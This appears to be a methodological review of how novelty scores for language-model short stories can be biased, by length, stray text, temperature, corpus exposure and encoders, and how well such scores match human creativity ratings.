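Li and colleagues ask every model for about 300 words, but some models follow such requests better than others. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) notes that instruction tuning and training on human preferences tend to make a model's output longer. A score that favours short texts therefore penalises these models for writing longer ones.

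Fairly small differences in story length could produce some of the gaps in the five-model table. Under the same assumptions as before, length alone could explain Qwen 1.5B's lead over Qwen 3B in KL divergence if Qwen 1.5B's stories were at least 15% shorter, for example 255 words instead of 300.

The number of chunks could matter even more for volume gain. If all chunks were equally atypical, a three-chunk story would have three times the gain of a one-chunk story, which is about the ratio between Qwen 3B's gain and GPT-4o's. Li and colleagues don't report word or chunk counts, so this explanation is only a possibility. If GPT-4o's stories were shorter, its KL divergence would also be too high relative to the other models'.

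The Llama models lead the Qwen models on both KL divergence and volume gain. A difference in story length can't explain both leads, because length moves the two scores in opposite directions. Longer Llama stories could help explain the lead in volume gain but would make the lead in KL divergence harder to explain, and shorter stories would do the reverse.

There is some evidence that length matters less for embedding-based scores. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports the average length and embedding diversity of 13 models' answers on 15 tasks. Answers to school mathematics problems averaged 137 words and had a diversity of 0.128, while answers to TruthfulQA averaged 142 words and had a diversity of 0.262. Over all 15 tasks, the correlation between length and diversity is only about 0.33. However, the differences between tasks are so large that they could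 easily hide an effect of length. Comparing shorter and longer answers to the same prompts would be a better test.

*Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues, 2025) reproduced an existing method that trains a model to prefer the more diverse of its own stories. The stories the method selected were, on average, 50 words shorter than the ones it rejected. Divergent semantic integration, a score based on the distances between the embeddings of a story's words, has the opposite bias and favours longer stories.

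Deshpande and colleagues control for length in two ways. For training, they pair only stories whose lengths are within five words of each other. For evaluation, they compare each story only with others of the same length. They collected 800,000 stories, grouped them by word count and divided each group into ten equal bands by diversity. A new 120-word story gets a rank from 0 to 9 according to where its diversity falls among the other 120-word stories. The same procedure would work for novelty, preferably with human stories in the comparison groups, since all 800,000 stories came from two language models.

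Scoring windows of a fixed size is simpler. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compares the vocabulary of human and machine-written texts by sliding a 100-word window along each text and averaging the results. Averaging KL divergence over 200-word windows would similarly give every model the same floor, but it would not measure how a story develops from one window to the next.

### Formatting and off-topic text

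A chatbot may put a heading above its story, add a comment such as "Here is the revised version" or list the changes it made in response to feedback. Li and colleagues instruct every agent to return only the story, but they don't describe checking that the outputs contained nothing else. Small models probably fail to follow such an instruction more often.

A few stray words can noticeably raise the KL divergence. A word that makes up a millionth of the corpus adds about 0.03 nats to the score of a 300-word story if it occurs once. Five such words would add about 0.14 nats, nearly the whole gap between the two Qwen models. Classic science fiction novels probably use words such as *feedback* and *revised* more than once per million words, but a comment can easily include rarer ones. Headings and comments are also unlike anything in the body of a novel, so they probably raise both embedding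 scores. Stray text, unlike length, could therefore help explain why the Llama models lead on all three measures.

Off-topic output is a related problem. If a prompt asks for a quarrel between two scientists and the model writes an essay on research ethics, the essay will probably be far from every passage in the novels, so it counts as novel even though the model failed at the task.

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) deal with both problems when they reward a model for diversity. They check whether each story follows the prompt, is complete and contains no comments about itself. Malformed text receives a fixed penalty, and a story earns no diversity reward unless it passes a quality threshold. They also penalise changes in length during training, because models could otherwise learn to write shorter stories.

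To compare base models, a researcher could apply the same checks after generation. Deleting a comment that precedes a story is better than discarding the story, because discarding would remove more stories from some models than from others. The researcher should report the share of stories that needed cleaning beside the scores.

### Decoding settings

The same temperature and top-p settings affect models differently, because they act on probabilities that differ from one model to another. Suppose one model gives its most likely next token a probability of 0.92. A top-p of 0.9 then removes every alternative. If another model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the same top-p keeps the first three.

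The highest usable temperature also differs between models. At a temperature of 2.0, most of the models in *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) gave incoherent answers, so the study used 1.0 for three families of open models, including Qwen. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 generally increased or maintained the variety of words, but reduced it for DeepSeek's model in Czech. Several of Anthropic's models were close to human texts at both temperatures.

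Li and colleagues tested other settings only with Llama 3B, and they report the effect on GPT-4o's grades rather than on the novelty scores. Higher temperatures improved the grades for scientific concepts and world-building and lowered those for logic. It is therefore unknown whether the ranking of the five models would stay the same at a different temperature.

Some researchers use each model's recommended settings instead, as Wang and colleagues do for 26 models. This shows what users are likely to get, but it doesn't hold the settings constant across models. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, switching a pretrained-only model from its recommended settings to the ones shared by all models lowered embedding diversity by 11%, and two other diversity measures by 18% and 3%. These changes are small compared with the 62% fall in embedding diversity when the model was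 trained further to reason. But the gaps in the LLM Review experiment are also much smaller than 62%. GPT-4o's nearest-neighbour distance is only 12% below Llama 3B's, so a change of settings could plausibly matter there.

Testing each model at several temperatures avoids having to choose a single one. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) does this for different kinds of text generator and compares their perplexity at equal entropy, because a generator can lower its perplexity just by becoming repetitive. For stories, a researcher could plot novelty against coherence at each temperature and see which model is more novel at the same level of coherence. Padmakumar and colleagues drew a similar plot for OLMo-7B at temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0. New word sequences became more common as the temperature rose, but the temperature that best balanced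 novelty and quality was different for each task. A single temperature could therefore favour one model on poems and another on stories.

### Unequal exposure to the reference corpus

The models may not have been trained on the same science fiction. If GPT-4o's training data included most of the 1,003 novels in the corpus and Qwen's included only a few, GPT-4o might borrow more from them and get lower novelty scores. Qwen might borrow just as much from novels outside the corpus. The scores would correctly measure distance from these 1,003 books, but they wouldn't show which model depends less on its training data.

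Padmakumar and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each model with its own training text, using Dolma for OLMo and the Pile for Pythia. Because the two model families then have different reference corpora, the researchers also score human answers to the same prompts against both. In one task, the prompts ask for solutions to practical problems using everyday objects.

| Share of five-word sequences absent from the corpus | OLMo-7B and Dolma | Pythia-12B and the Pile |
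|---|---|---|
| Model's solutions | 0.520 | 0.667 |
| Human solutions | 0.601 | 0.748 |
| Shortfall | 0.081 | 0.081 |

The difference in originality between Pythia and OLMo disappears once the human score is subtracted. Pythia's raw score is much higher, but the human solutions, which are the same in both columns, also score 0.147 higher against the Pile.

The choice of corpus may even reverse a conclusion. Lu, Sclar and colleagues found that training on human feedback lowered the Creativity Index, while Padmakumar and colleagues found more new sequences in OLMo-7B's output after instruction tuning. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the corpora may explain the disagreement, since they compared output with the model's own training data, while the Creativity Index uses general web text. They tested only one pair of models, so other explanations are possible.

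The companies behind GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen haven't published their full training data, which rules out this approach for the models in the LLM Review experiment. A practical alternative would be a second reference corpus of science fiction published after all five models finished training, so that none of them had seen it. If a model ranked low against the classic novels but not against the newer fiction, exposure to the classics would be a likely reason. Differences in period and style could also change the ranking, so researchers would need to score human stories against both collections.

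### Encoder bias

Using one encoder for all models makes the calculation identical, but any bias in the encoder can still favour some models. For example, *all-mpnet-base-v2* may place explanation and storytelling further apart than two different plots. A model whose stories often stop to explain invented technology would then score as more novel than one that tells stranger stories through action and dialogue.

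Comparing single sentences with 250-word chunks could also favour a model that writes many short lines of dialogue. A human baseline, like the one Davydov and colleagues use, helps correct for how similarity scores vary with length or subject.

The best check is to repeat the comparison with several encoders, including one trained to recognise style. The raw values will differ between encoders, so only the order of the models and their distances from the human baseline are worth comparing. Su and colleagues likewise judge diversity measures by how they rank datasets, not by their absolute values. If a model leads with only one of three encoders, its lead may reflect that encoder more than the stories.

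### Incoherent stories

A weak model can seem novel because it writes nonsense, and the share of nonsense differs between models. In Davydov and colleagues' samples from four SmolLM2 models, that share ranged from 0% to 16%. Removing the nonsense texts could change the ranking of two models whose scores are as close as those of the Llama models.

Llama 1B's slightly higher novelty and lower grades could result from a few incoherent stories, or from equally unusual ideas written less skilfully. Reading the highest-scoring stories from each model would help to decide between these explanations.

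A quality filter is one remedy, but if the models fail on different prompts, their average scores will cover different sets of prompts. Suppose Llama 3B writes acceptable stories for 95 prompts and Llama 1B for 70. If the 25 extra prompts are difficult and lead to unusual stories, Llama 3B's average will rise just because it includes them. The comparison should therefore use only the prompts for which both models wrote acceptable stories.

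### Comparing changes within models

Comparing each model with itself removes many of these problems. If a model always adds a heading, the heading raises its score both before and after LLM Review, so its effect mostly cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The effect of the model's exposure to the corpus mostly cancels too. *One Model, Many Modes* defines novelty this way, as the distance between a response and the closest of the same model's default responses. It also requires candidate prompts to meet a quality threshold, because a prompt could otherwise score highest by making the model incoherent.

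The subtraction doesn't correct for anything that changes with the method, such as story length. If three rounds of revision lengthen one model's stories but not another's, the gains are no more comparable than the original scores. This may have happened with Llama 3B and Qwen 3B.

Gains can show which model responds more to a writing method, but not which model's stories are furthest from existing fiction. A model with very conventional default stories can improve a great deal and still end up closer to the novels than a model that was unusual from the start. If novelty is defined as distance from the default, a story could even score higher by becoming more like the human corpus.

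### A procedure for a fair comparison

These remedies can be combined in one procedure:

1. Give every model the same prompts and the same requested length. Record the number of words and chunks in each story.
2. Remove headings and comments from all the texts by the same rule. Discard incoherent and off-topic stories, and keep only the prompts for which every model has an acceptable story.
3. Cut the stories and the corpus into pieces of equal length before scoring them.
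4. Score human stories in the same way. Ideally, people would write them for the same prompts, and none of the stories would be in the corpus or in the models' training data.
5. Subtract one model's score from the other's on each prompt, then average the differences.
6. Repeat the comparison at several temperatures, with other encoders and with a second corpus.
7. If the models are part of a larger writing system, report what each one scores alone.

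Pairing the stories by prompt, as in the fifth step, makes small differences easier to detect. Some prompts lead almost any writer to an unusual story, and subtracting the paired scores removes this shared effect. Padmakumar and colleagues use a paired test to compare each model with human answers to the same 250 prompts. Wang and colleagues select unusual prompts by the average novelty of all the models' answers, rather than separately for each model, so every model is also scored on the same prompts.

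SciFi-100 contains only prompts, so people would have to write new stories to provide a human baseline. Passages from held-out novels are easier to obtain but not ideal, because a 300-word story has to introduce its characters and finish its plot, while a passage of the same length from a novel can rely on what came before. Very short stories written by people would be a closer match.

### A worked example with invented numbers

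Suppose models A and B each receive 100 prompts for a 300-word story. Model A always writes 200 words and Model B always writes 400. Both write acceptable stories for 81 of the prompts. The table gives the average KL divergence, in nats, from a corpus of classic science fiction. All the numbers are invented.

| Measurement | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stories | 2.75 | 2.45 | A |
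| Human stories of the same length | 2.70 | 2.20 | |
| Full stories minus human stories | 0.05 | 0.25 | B |
| First 200 words only | 2.75 | 2.92 | B |
| First 200 words of human stories | 2.70 | 2.70 | |
| First 200 words minus human stories | 0.05 | 0.22 | B |

Model A scores 0.30 higher than Model B on the full stories, but its stories are half as long. Human stories of 200 words score 0.50 higher than human stories of 400 words, so Model B is further from the corpus relative to human writing of the same length.

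Cutting every story to 200 words also ranks the models in the same order. At equal lengths, the human baseline is the same for both models, so subtracting it can't change which one scores higher. Subtracting the baseline does show that Model A's vocabulary is hardly more unusual than a human author's, which can't be seen from the score of 2.75 alone.

Model B's lead at 200 words is 0.17. If the differences on the 81 prompts have a standard deviation of 0.45, the standard error is 0.45/√81 = 0.05, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.27. If we ignored the pairing and each model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error would be 0.09 and the interval would include zero.

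One remaining weakness is that the first 200 words of Model B's stories are openings, while Model A's stories are complete. Openings may contain more names and description. Asking Model B for 200-word stories would test whether this accounts for its lead.

The researcher then repeats the calculation with a corpus of recent science fiction, and Model B's lead falls to 0.02, with the same standard error of 0.05. Model B's word choice is therefore further than Model A's from classic science fiction, but the two models don't clearly differ in their distance from recent science fiction.

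## Do higher scores mean more creative writing?

A higher novelty score is weak evidence of more creative writing. None of the studies below compared human ratings with embedding volume gain or KL divergence from a corpus. Li and colleagues ran a human study for *LLM Review*, but it checked GPT-4o's grades, not the novelty scores. Most of the direct evidence concerns surprisal and new word sequences.

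### Readers' ratings of 200 stories

Tutone and colleagues asked 115 people to rate the study's 100 human-written and 100 machine-written stories without telling them who or what wrote each one. Readers gave each story 1 to 5 points on eleven qualities, including novelty, surprise, value and overall creativity. The researchers collected 441 sets of ratings, about 2.2 per story, and calculated the rank correlation between each automatic score and the ratings for each quality. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the stories in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated.

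The Creativity Index, which measures how little of a text someone could assemble from existing web pages, had a correlation of 0.07 with rated creativity. Its correlations with the other ten qualities were no higher than 0.11. Perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal, had weak negative correlations with almost all of the qualities. The strongest were −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration, so readers slightly preferred the more predictable stories. They also tended to give lower creativity ratings to stories whose sentences were further apart in embedding space.

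With 200 stories, chance can easily move the correlation of 0.07 by 0.14 in either direction, so the true value could be slightly negative or as high as about 0.2. Disagreement among readers also pulls the correlation towards zero, because two ratings are a poor estimate of what readers generally think.

A second study helps estimate how much this disagreement matters. In *CLIN* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026), five people rated the creativity of 200 short literary texts in Persian. Their averaged ratings had a reliability of only 0.49, where 1 means no random disagreement. If Tutone and colleagues' readers agreed equally little, an average of 2.2 ratings would have a reliability of about 0.30. Even a perfect measure of creativity would then correlate with those averages at only about 0.55, the square root of 0.30. Correcting for this would raise the Creativity Index's correlation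 from 0.07 to about 0.13, which is still very weak.

Translation may have hidden some agreement too. Each story was available in English and Italian, and 105 of the 115 readers were native Italian speakers. Anyone who chose the Italian version of an English story read a language model's translation, while the automatic scores presumably used the English text. A translation can lose surprising phrases even if it keeps a surprising plot, and the Creativity Index depends entirely on phrases. Repeating the study with all readers using the English text would remove this doubt.

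### Professional writers' judgements of single expressions

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge individual expressions in context, because a rating for a whole story can't show which phrases a reader found creative. Fifty of the passages were extracts of about 400 words from *New Yorker* fiction, and two open OLMo models wrote another 50 from summaries of those extracts. Three writers read each passage. For every highlighted expression, they recorded whether it made sense by itself, whether it fitted the context and whether it was novel. An expression counted as creative if it met all three conditions. The study collected 8,618 annotations, including those from a small follow-up on GPT-5 and Claude 4.1.

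The novelty score in this study is a perplexity calculated from counts of word sequences in the OLMo models' training text. For each word, a program finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the training text and calculates how often the word follows that run, with rarer continuations giving a higher score.

Writers were more likely to judge an expression creative if it was more novel. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the score multiplied the odds of a "creative" judgement by 1.96. But about 91% of the judgements on the most novel quarter of expressions were "not creative".

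The two results are consistent because creative expressions are rare. The writers marked only about 7% of expressions as novel. If an expression starts with a 5% chance of being creative, multiplying the odds by 1.96 raises the chance to about 9%, so about 91% of such expressions would still be uncreative. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a particular phrase is creative. But the 91% alone doesn't show that the score is useless, since most expressions at any level of novelty are uncreative.

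About a quarter of the creative expressions scored below the average novelty, including "Even when you're here, you're not here", which one writer praised for showing the narrator's emotional distance. Every word in it is common, and so are most of its word sequences. Other expressions were highly novel but didn't fit their context, such as GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs".

High scores also meant different things in human and machine writing. In the *New Yorker* extracts, novel expressions fitted their context as well as ordinary ones. In the passages by OLMo-2, the larger and newer model, each additional standard deviation of novelty reduced an expression's odds of fitting its context by 38%, compared with 16% for the older OLMo model. A language model could therefore match a human author's novelty score while using more phrases that don't fit their context.

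### When "creative" means "written by a person"

Lu, Liu and colleagues tested whether perplexity and the Creativity Index could separate creative from uncreative texts in three fields. For film plots, people wrote the creative set and language models wrote the uncreative set. For practical problems, the creative solutions use everyday objects in unconventional ways. For research ideas, the creative set is papers accepted by a machine-learning conference, and the uncreative set is rejected papers with similar soundness and presentation scores.

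| Field | Creativity Index: creative | Creativity Index: uncreative | Perplexity: creative | Perplexity: uncreative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film plots | 0.72 | 0.53 | 7.03 | 7.36 |
| Practical problems | 0.76 | 0.75 | 13.98 | 14.11 |
| Research ideas | 0.71 | 0.71 | 8.62 | 8.50 |

Perplexity does not distinguish the creative set from the uncreative set in any of the three fields. The differences between the sets are small compared with the variation within them, and the uncreative set has the higher perplexity in two of the fields.

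The Creativity Index separates the two sets of texts only for film plots, where the label records who wrote the text. A perfect detector of machine writing would also pass this test perfectly, even if it measured nothing related to creativity. The labels in the other two fields depend more on the idea. The test on practical problems was hard for any score based on wording, because Lu, Liu and colleagues had rewritten both sets of solutions in a consistent style. The labels are also imperfect. In a check of 30 pairs from each field, annotators agreed with them 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

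The same problem affects a more favourable result. Saakyan and colleagues found that the Creativity Index predicted which of two passages expert writers preferred, with an odds ratio of 1.66. But in each pair, a trained writer had written one imitation of a famous author and a language model had written the other. Human writing generally scores higher on this index, so if the experts mostly preferred the human passages, the index could have predicted their preferences just by distinguishing people from models. Testing the index on pairs of passages by two human writers would rule out this explanation.

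### Where scores and human judgements agree

The strongest support for a score of this kind comes from the Persian study. Modarres and colleagues rescaled each text's perplexity to between 0 and 1 and multiplied it by the distance between the text's embedding and the average embedding for its topic. The product had a rank correlation of 0.45 with rated originality. This is a good result because the originality ratings had a reliability of about 0.40, which would limit even a perfect measure to a correlation of about 0.63.

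But the conditions were unusually favourable. Many of the texts are a single sentence, so one unexpected metaphor can determine both the score and the rating. All are well-formed, so none could get a high perplexity by being nonsense. Originality is also only part of creativity, and human ratings of the two correlated at 0.58 in the same study.

*CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.78 between automatic and human rankings of the creativity of computer programs. Three master's students in computer science supplied the human judgements. The automatic score multiplies quality by novelty. Quality is 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Novelty is the program's distance from earlier solutions, which combines embedding distance with the share of four-character sequences that the programs don't have in common.

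Agreement about which programs work could produce nearly all of this correlation. Suppose half the ranked programs fail their tests and the students rank every failure below every success. A novelty score that ordered the successes at random would still give an average correlation of about 0.80 in a large sample. A failure rate of one half is realistic, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 53.8% and 48.2% of the problems in the two parts of the benchmark. Ranking only the programs that work would show whether the students and the score also agree about novelty.

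Embedding measures can also match human ratings of diversity. Ba and colleagues compared their measure, PLDiv, with existing ratings of sets of ten answers, using 200 sets for each of three writing tasks. PLDiv matched the ratings well for dialogue replies and completions of three-word prompts, but less well for story endings. The story sets contained many exact duplicates, which PLDiv ignores by design, while people's ratings depended strongly on the number of different endings. PLDiv agreed better with the ratings once the duplicates were removed.

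There is little reason to expect these results to carry over to the creativity of stories. Someone rating diversity only has to notice whether the answers differ, and ten different pieces of nonsense can be as diverse as ten good stories. Ba and colleagues state that PLDiv doesn't measure quality. Diversity is also a property of a set, so a high rating doesn't show which stories in the set are creative.

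Programs also differ from stories in that running a program shows whether it works, and a student can judge its novelty by comparing it with the earlier solution. No such test exists for a story, and readers judge its novelty against whatever they have read. They may disagree about whether a strange passage is a flaw or the best thing in it.

### Shuffling a story's words

Nonsense can get a high score because it also differs from ordinary text. Shuffling a story's words and scoring it again is a simple check for this. A score that measures creativity should fall sharply, but most of these scores stay the same or rise.

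| Score | Effect of shuffling |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | No change |
| N-gram novelty and Creativity Index | Rise towards their maximum |
| Surprisal | Rises |
| Nearest-neighbour distance and volume gain | Depend on how the encoder responds to word order |

Shuffling a story's words doesn't change its KL divergence, which depends only on word counts. But if a program averages KL divergence over shorter windows of the story, shuffling can change the average because it moves words from one window to another.

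The rise in surprisal doesn't depend on the scoring model. A 300-word story with a normal amount of repetition has roughly 2¹⁸⁰⁰ different word orders. Their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the average probability is at most 1 in 2¹⁸⁰⁰, and the average surprisal is at least 1,800 bits, or 6 bits per word. The human film plots above have a perplexity of about 7, or 2.8 bits per token, which is about 3.7 bits per word at four tokens for every three words. No scoring model can therefore make randomly shuffled stories, on average, as predictable as those plots.

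Modarres and colleagues measured the effect of milder damage. They deleted some of a text's tokens, shuffled others locally, and divided the damaged versions' average perplexity by the original's. Their quality score is r/(1 + r), where r is this ratio. Intact texts averaged 0.848, a ratio of about 5.6. When they shuffled half of each text's tokens before scoring it, the average fell to 0.614, a ratio of about 1.6, because further damage makes less difference to a text that is already garbled.

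This comparison is more useful than raw surprisal because reordering the words should make a startling sentence much less probable, but not a garbled one. However, the method tests whether sentences are coherent, so a dull, grammatical story would also pass.

A paraphrase can raise a score while still making sense. *GENIE* took 100 machine-written stories and compared each with paraphrases and with versions that changed one feature, such as the plot. It used stories by other language models as the reference. Paraphrasing raised the Creativity Index by 1.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.93 for changing the plot. The average embedding distance rose by 0.45 standard deviations for a paraphrase and 0.22 for a new plot, although *GENIE* treats this paraphrase effect as negligible. A researcher could easily add both the shuffling and paraphrasing checks to a new study, since shuffling takes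 almost no effort and a language model can write the paraphrases.

### Combining novelty with quality

Researchers have three main ways to stop noise from winning. The first is a filter, which discards texts below a minimum quality and ranks the rest by novelty. Davydov and colleagues did this when they kept only acceptable answers to mathematics problems and factual questions. The second is the product of novelty and quality, as in *CreativeBench*. The third is the harmonic mean, which *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* applies to the share of new word sequences, N, and a quality score, Q:

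harmonic mean = 2NQ / (N + Q)

These rules can rank the same two texts differently. For example, text A might be a wild but clumsy story that scores 0.9 on novelty and 0.3 on quality, while text B scores 0.5 on both.

| Rule | Text A | Text B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty alone | 0.90 | 0.50 | A |
| Filter with a minimum quality of 0.4 | discarded | 0.50 | B |
| Product | 0.27 | 0.25 | A |
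| Harmonic mean | 0.45 | 0.50 | B |

The harmonic mean of novelty and quality is their product divided by their average, so among texts with similar products it favours the one whose two scores are closer together. Whether that is right depends on the purpose. An editor looking for ideas to develop might want text A, while a magazine that needs something to print would choose text B.

The filter's result depends on the threshold. With a minimum quality of 0.25 instead of 0.4, both texts would pass and A would win by a wide margin. Above the threshold, extra quality makes no difference. A filter works better for programs and mathematics answers, which are mostly either right or wrong, than for stories.

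The harmonic mean also requires novelty and quality to be on comparable scales. If a researcher halved every novelty value, A would have 0.45 and B 0.25. Their harmonic means would be 0.36 and 0.33, which would now put A ahead of B. The products would also halve, but their order would stay the same. Switching a KL divergence from nats to bits could therefore change the ranking by harmonic mean even if the texts stayed the same.

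Multiplying novelty by quality has a similar weakness if ordinary text doesn't score zero for novelty. A 300-word passage of ordinary text can easily have a KL divergence of 1.4 nats because of its length alone. If one story scores 2.2 and another 2.6, the second seems 18% more novel, but after subtracting the human baseline of 1.4 from both, it is 50% more novel. Subtracting the baseline can therefore change which story ranks higher after multiplying by quality.

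Both rules have to combine the scores for each text before averaging across texts. Suppose a model writes one story of pure nonsense, with a novelty of 1 and a quality of 0, and one copied story, with a novelty of 0 and a quality of 1. Each story gets zero under either rule. If the researcher averages first, the model gets 0.5 for both novelty and quality, so the product is 0.25 and the harmonic mean is 0.5, even though neither story is both novel and good. *CreativeBench* avoids this by multiplying the two values for each program and then averaging.

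A combined score should also appear beside its two parts, because it can rise while novelty falls. In *CreativeBench*, a method that repeatedly improves the prompt raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 0.509 to 0.567 on one set of problems. The average novelty of its programs fell from 1.64 to 1.60, while the share that worked rose from 36.4% to 38.3%. Padmakumar and colleagues report something similar for text, although they use "novelty" to mean the harmonic mean of originality and quality. Larger models and post-training raised this mean by improving quality. Prompting methods often raised originality but lowered quality.

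### AI judges as the source of the quality score

For stories, the quality score usually comes from another language model, so multiplying novelty by quality works only as well as that model judges quality. In Tutone and colleagues' study, Llama-3.3-70B gave every machine-written story 5 out of 5 for creativity, effectiveness and value, and gave the human stories an average of 4.90 for creativity. Human readers gave the machine-written stories 3.27 and the human stories 3.16, a difference small enough to be chance. When every story has the same quality score, the product ranks the stories by novelty alone.

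A judge can also be too strict to be useful. Lu, Liu and colleagues tried a filter that kept only film plots scoring at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. It kept three of the 300 plots, all written by people, but discarded the other 147 human plots.

The most serious weakness for this purpose is that model judges seem worse at finding faults than at finding novelty. Saakyan and colleagues asked several models to pick out the expressions that the professional writers had marked as novel or as not fitting their context. They used the F1 score, which is 100 if a model finds all the marked expressions and no others. GPT-5, with a few examples in its prompt, scored about 41 for novel expressions and 13.5 for those that didn't fit. Random choices scored 9.6 and 2.3, so the model did much better than chance on both. But a quality score is supposed to catch expressions that don't fit,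 and these became more common in the OLMo models' writing as its novelty rose.

Judgements also change with the wording of the question. Lu, Liu and colleagues asked a model whether a solution was conventional, then whether it was unconventional, and its two answers contradicted each other about 20% of the time. In the Persian study, rewording the instructions changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings so much that its old and new fluency ratings had a correlation of only 0.33. Giving the judges examples, taking a majority vote among models and having them debate brought no consistent improvement.

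Model judges agree only modestly with human readers, even on a fixed question. In the Persian study, the average correlation between seven judges and human creativity ratings was 0.34 for human texts and 0.20 for machine-written ones. For originality, the average was about 0.40 for both. On Tutone and colleagues' human stories, a different kind of rank correlation was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Disagreement among human raters also limits these figures. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

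Specialised judges are a possible alternative. Saakyan and colleagues tested a model trained on pairs of machine-written passages and experts' edited versions. Higher scores from this model were associated with higher odds that an expression was creative (odds ratio 1.30) and that it fitted its context (1.33). But in *GENIE*, another trained judge's scores for stories fell by 0.94 standard deviations after a paraphrase meant to leave the content unchanged. The paraphrases may have been less pleasant to read, which would justify lower scores for the prose, but the scores would still be a poor guide to the quality of the ideas.

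If a researcher asks the judge how creative a story is and multiplies the answer by a novelty score, novelty counts twice. Asking only whether the story is coherent and follows the prompt keeps the judge's rating separate from novelty. Including a few shuffled stories would then test the judge directly. If the judge gives shuffled stories 2 out of 5 and good stories 4, a shuffled story with twice the novelty of a good one would get the same combined score.
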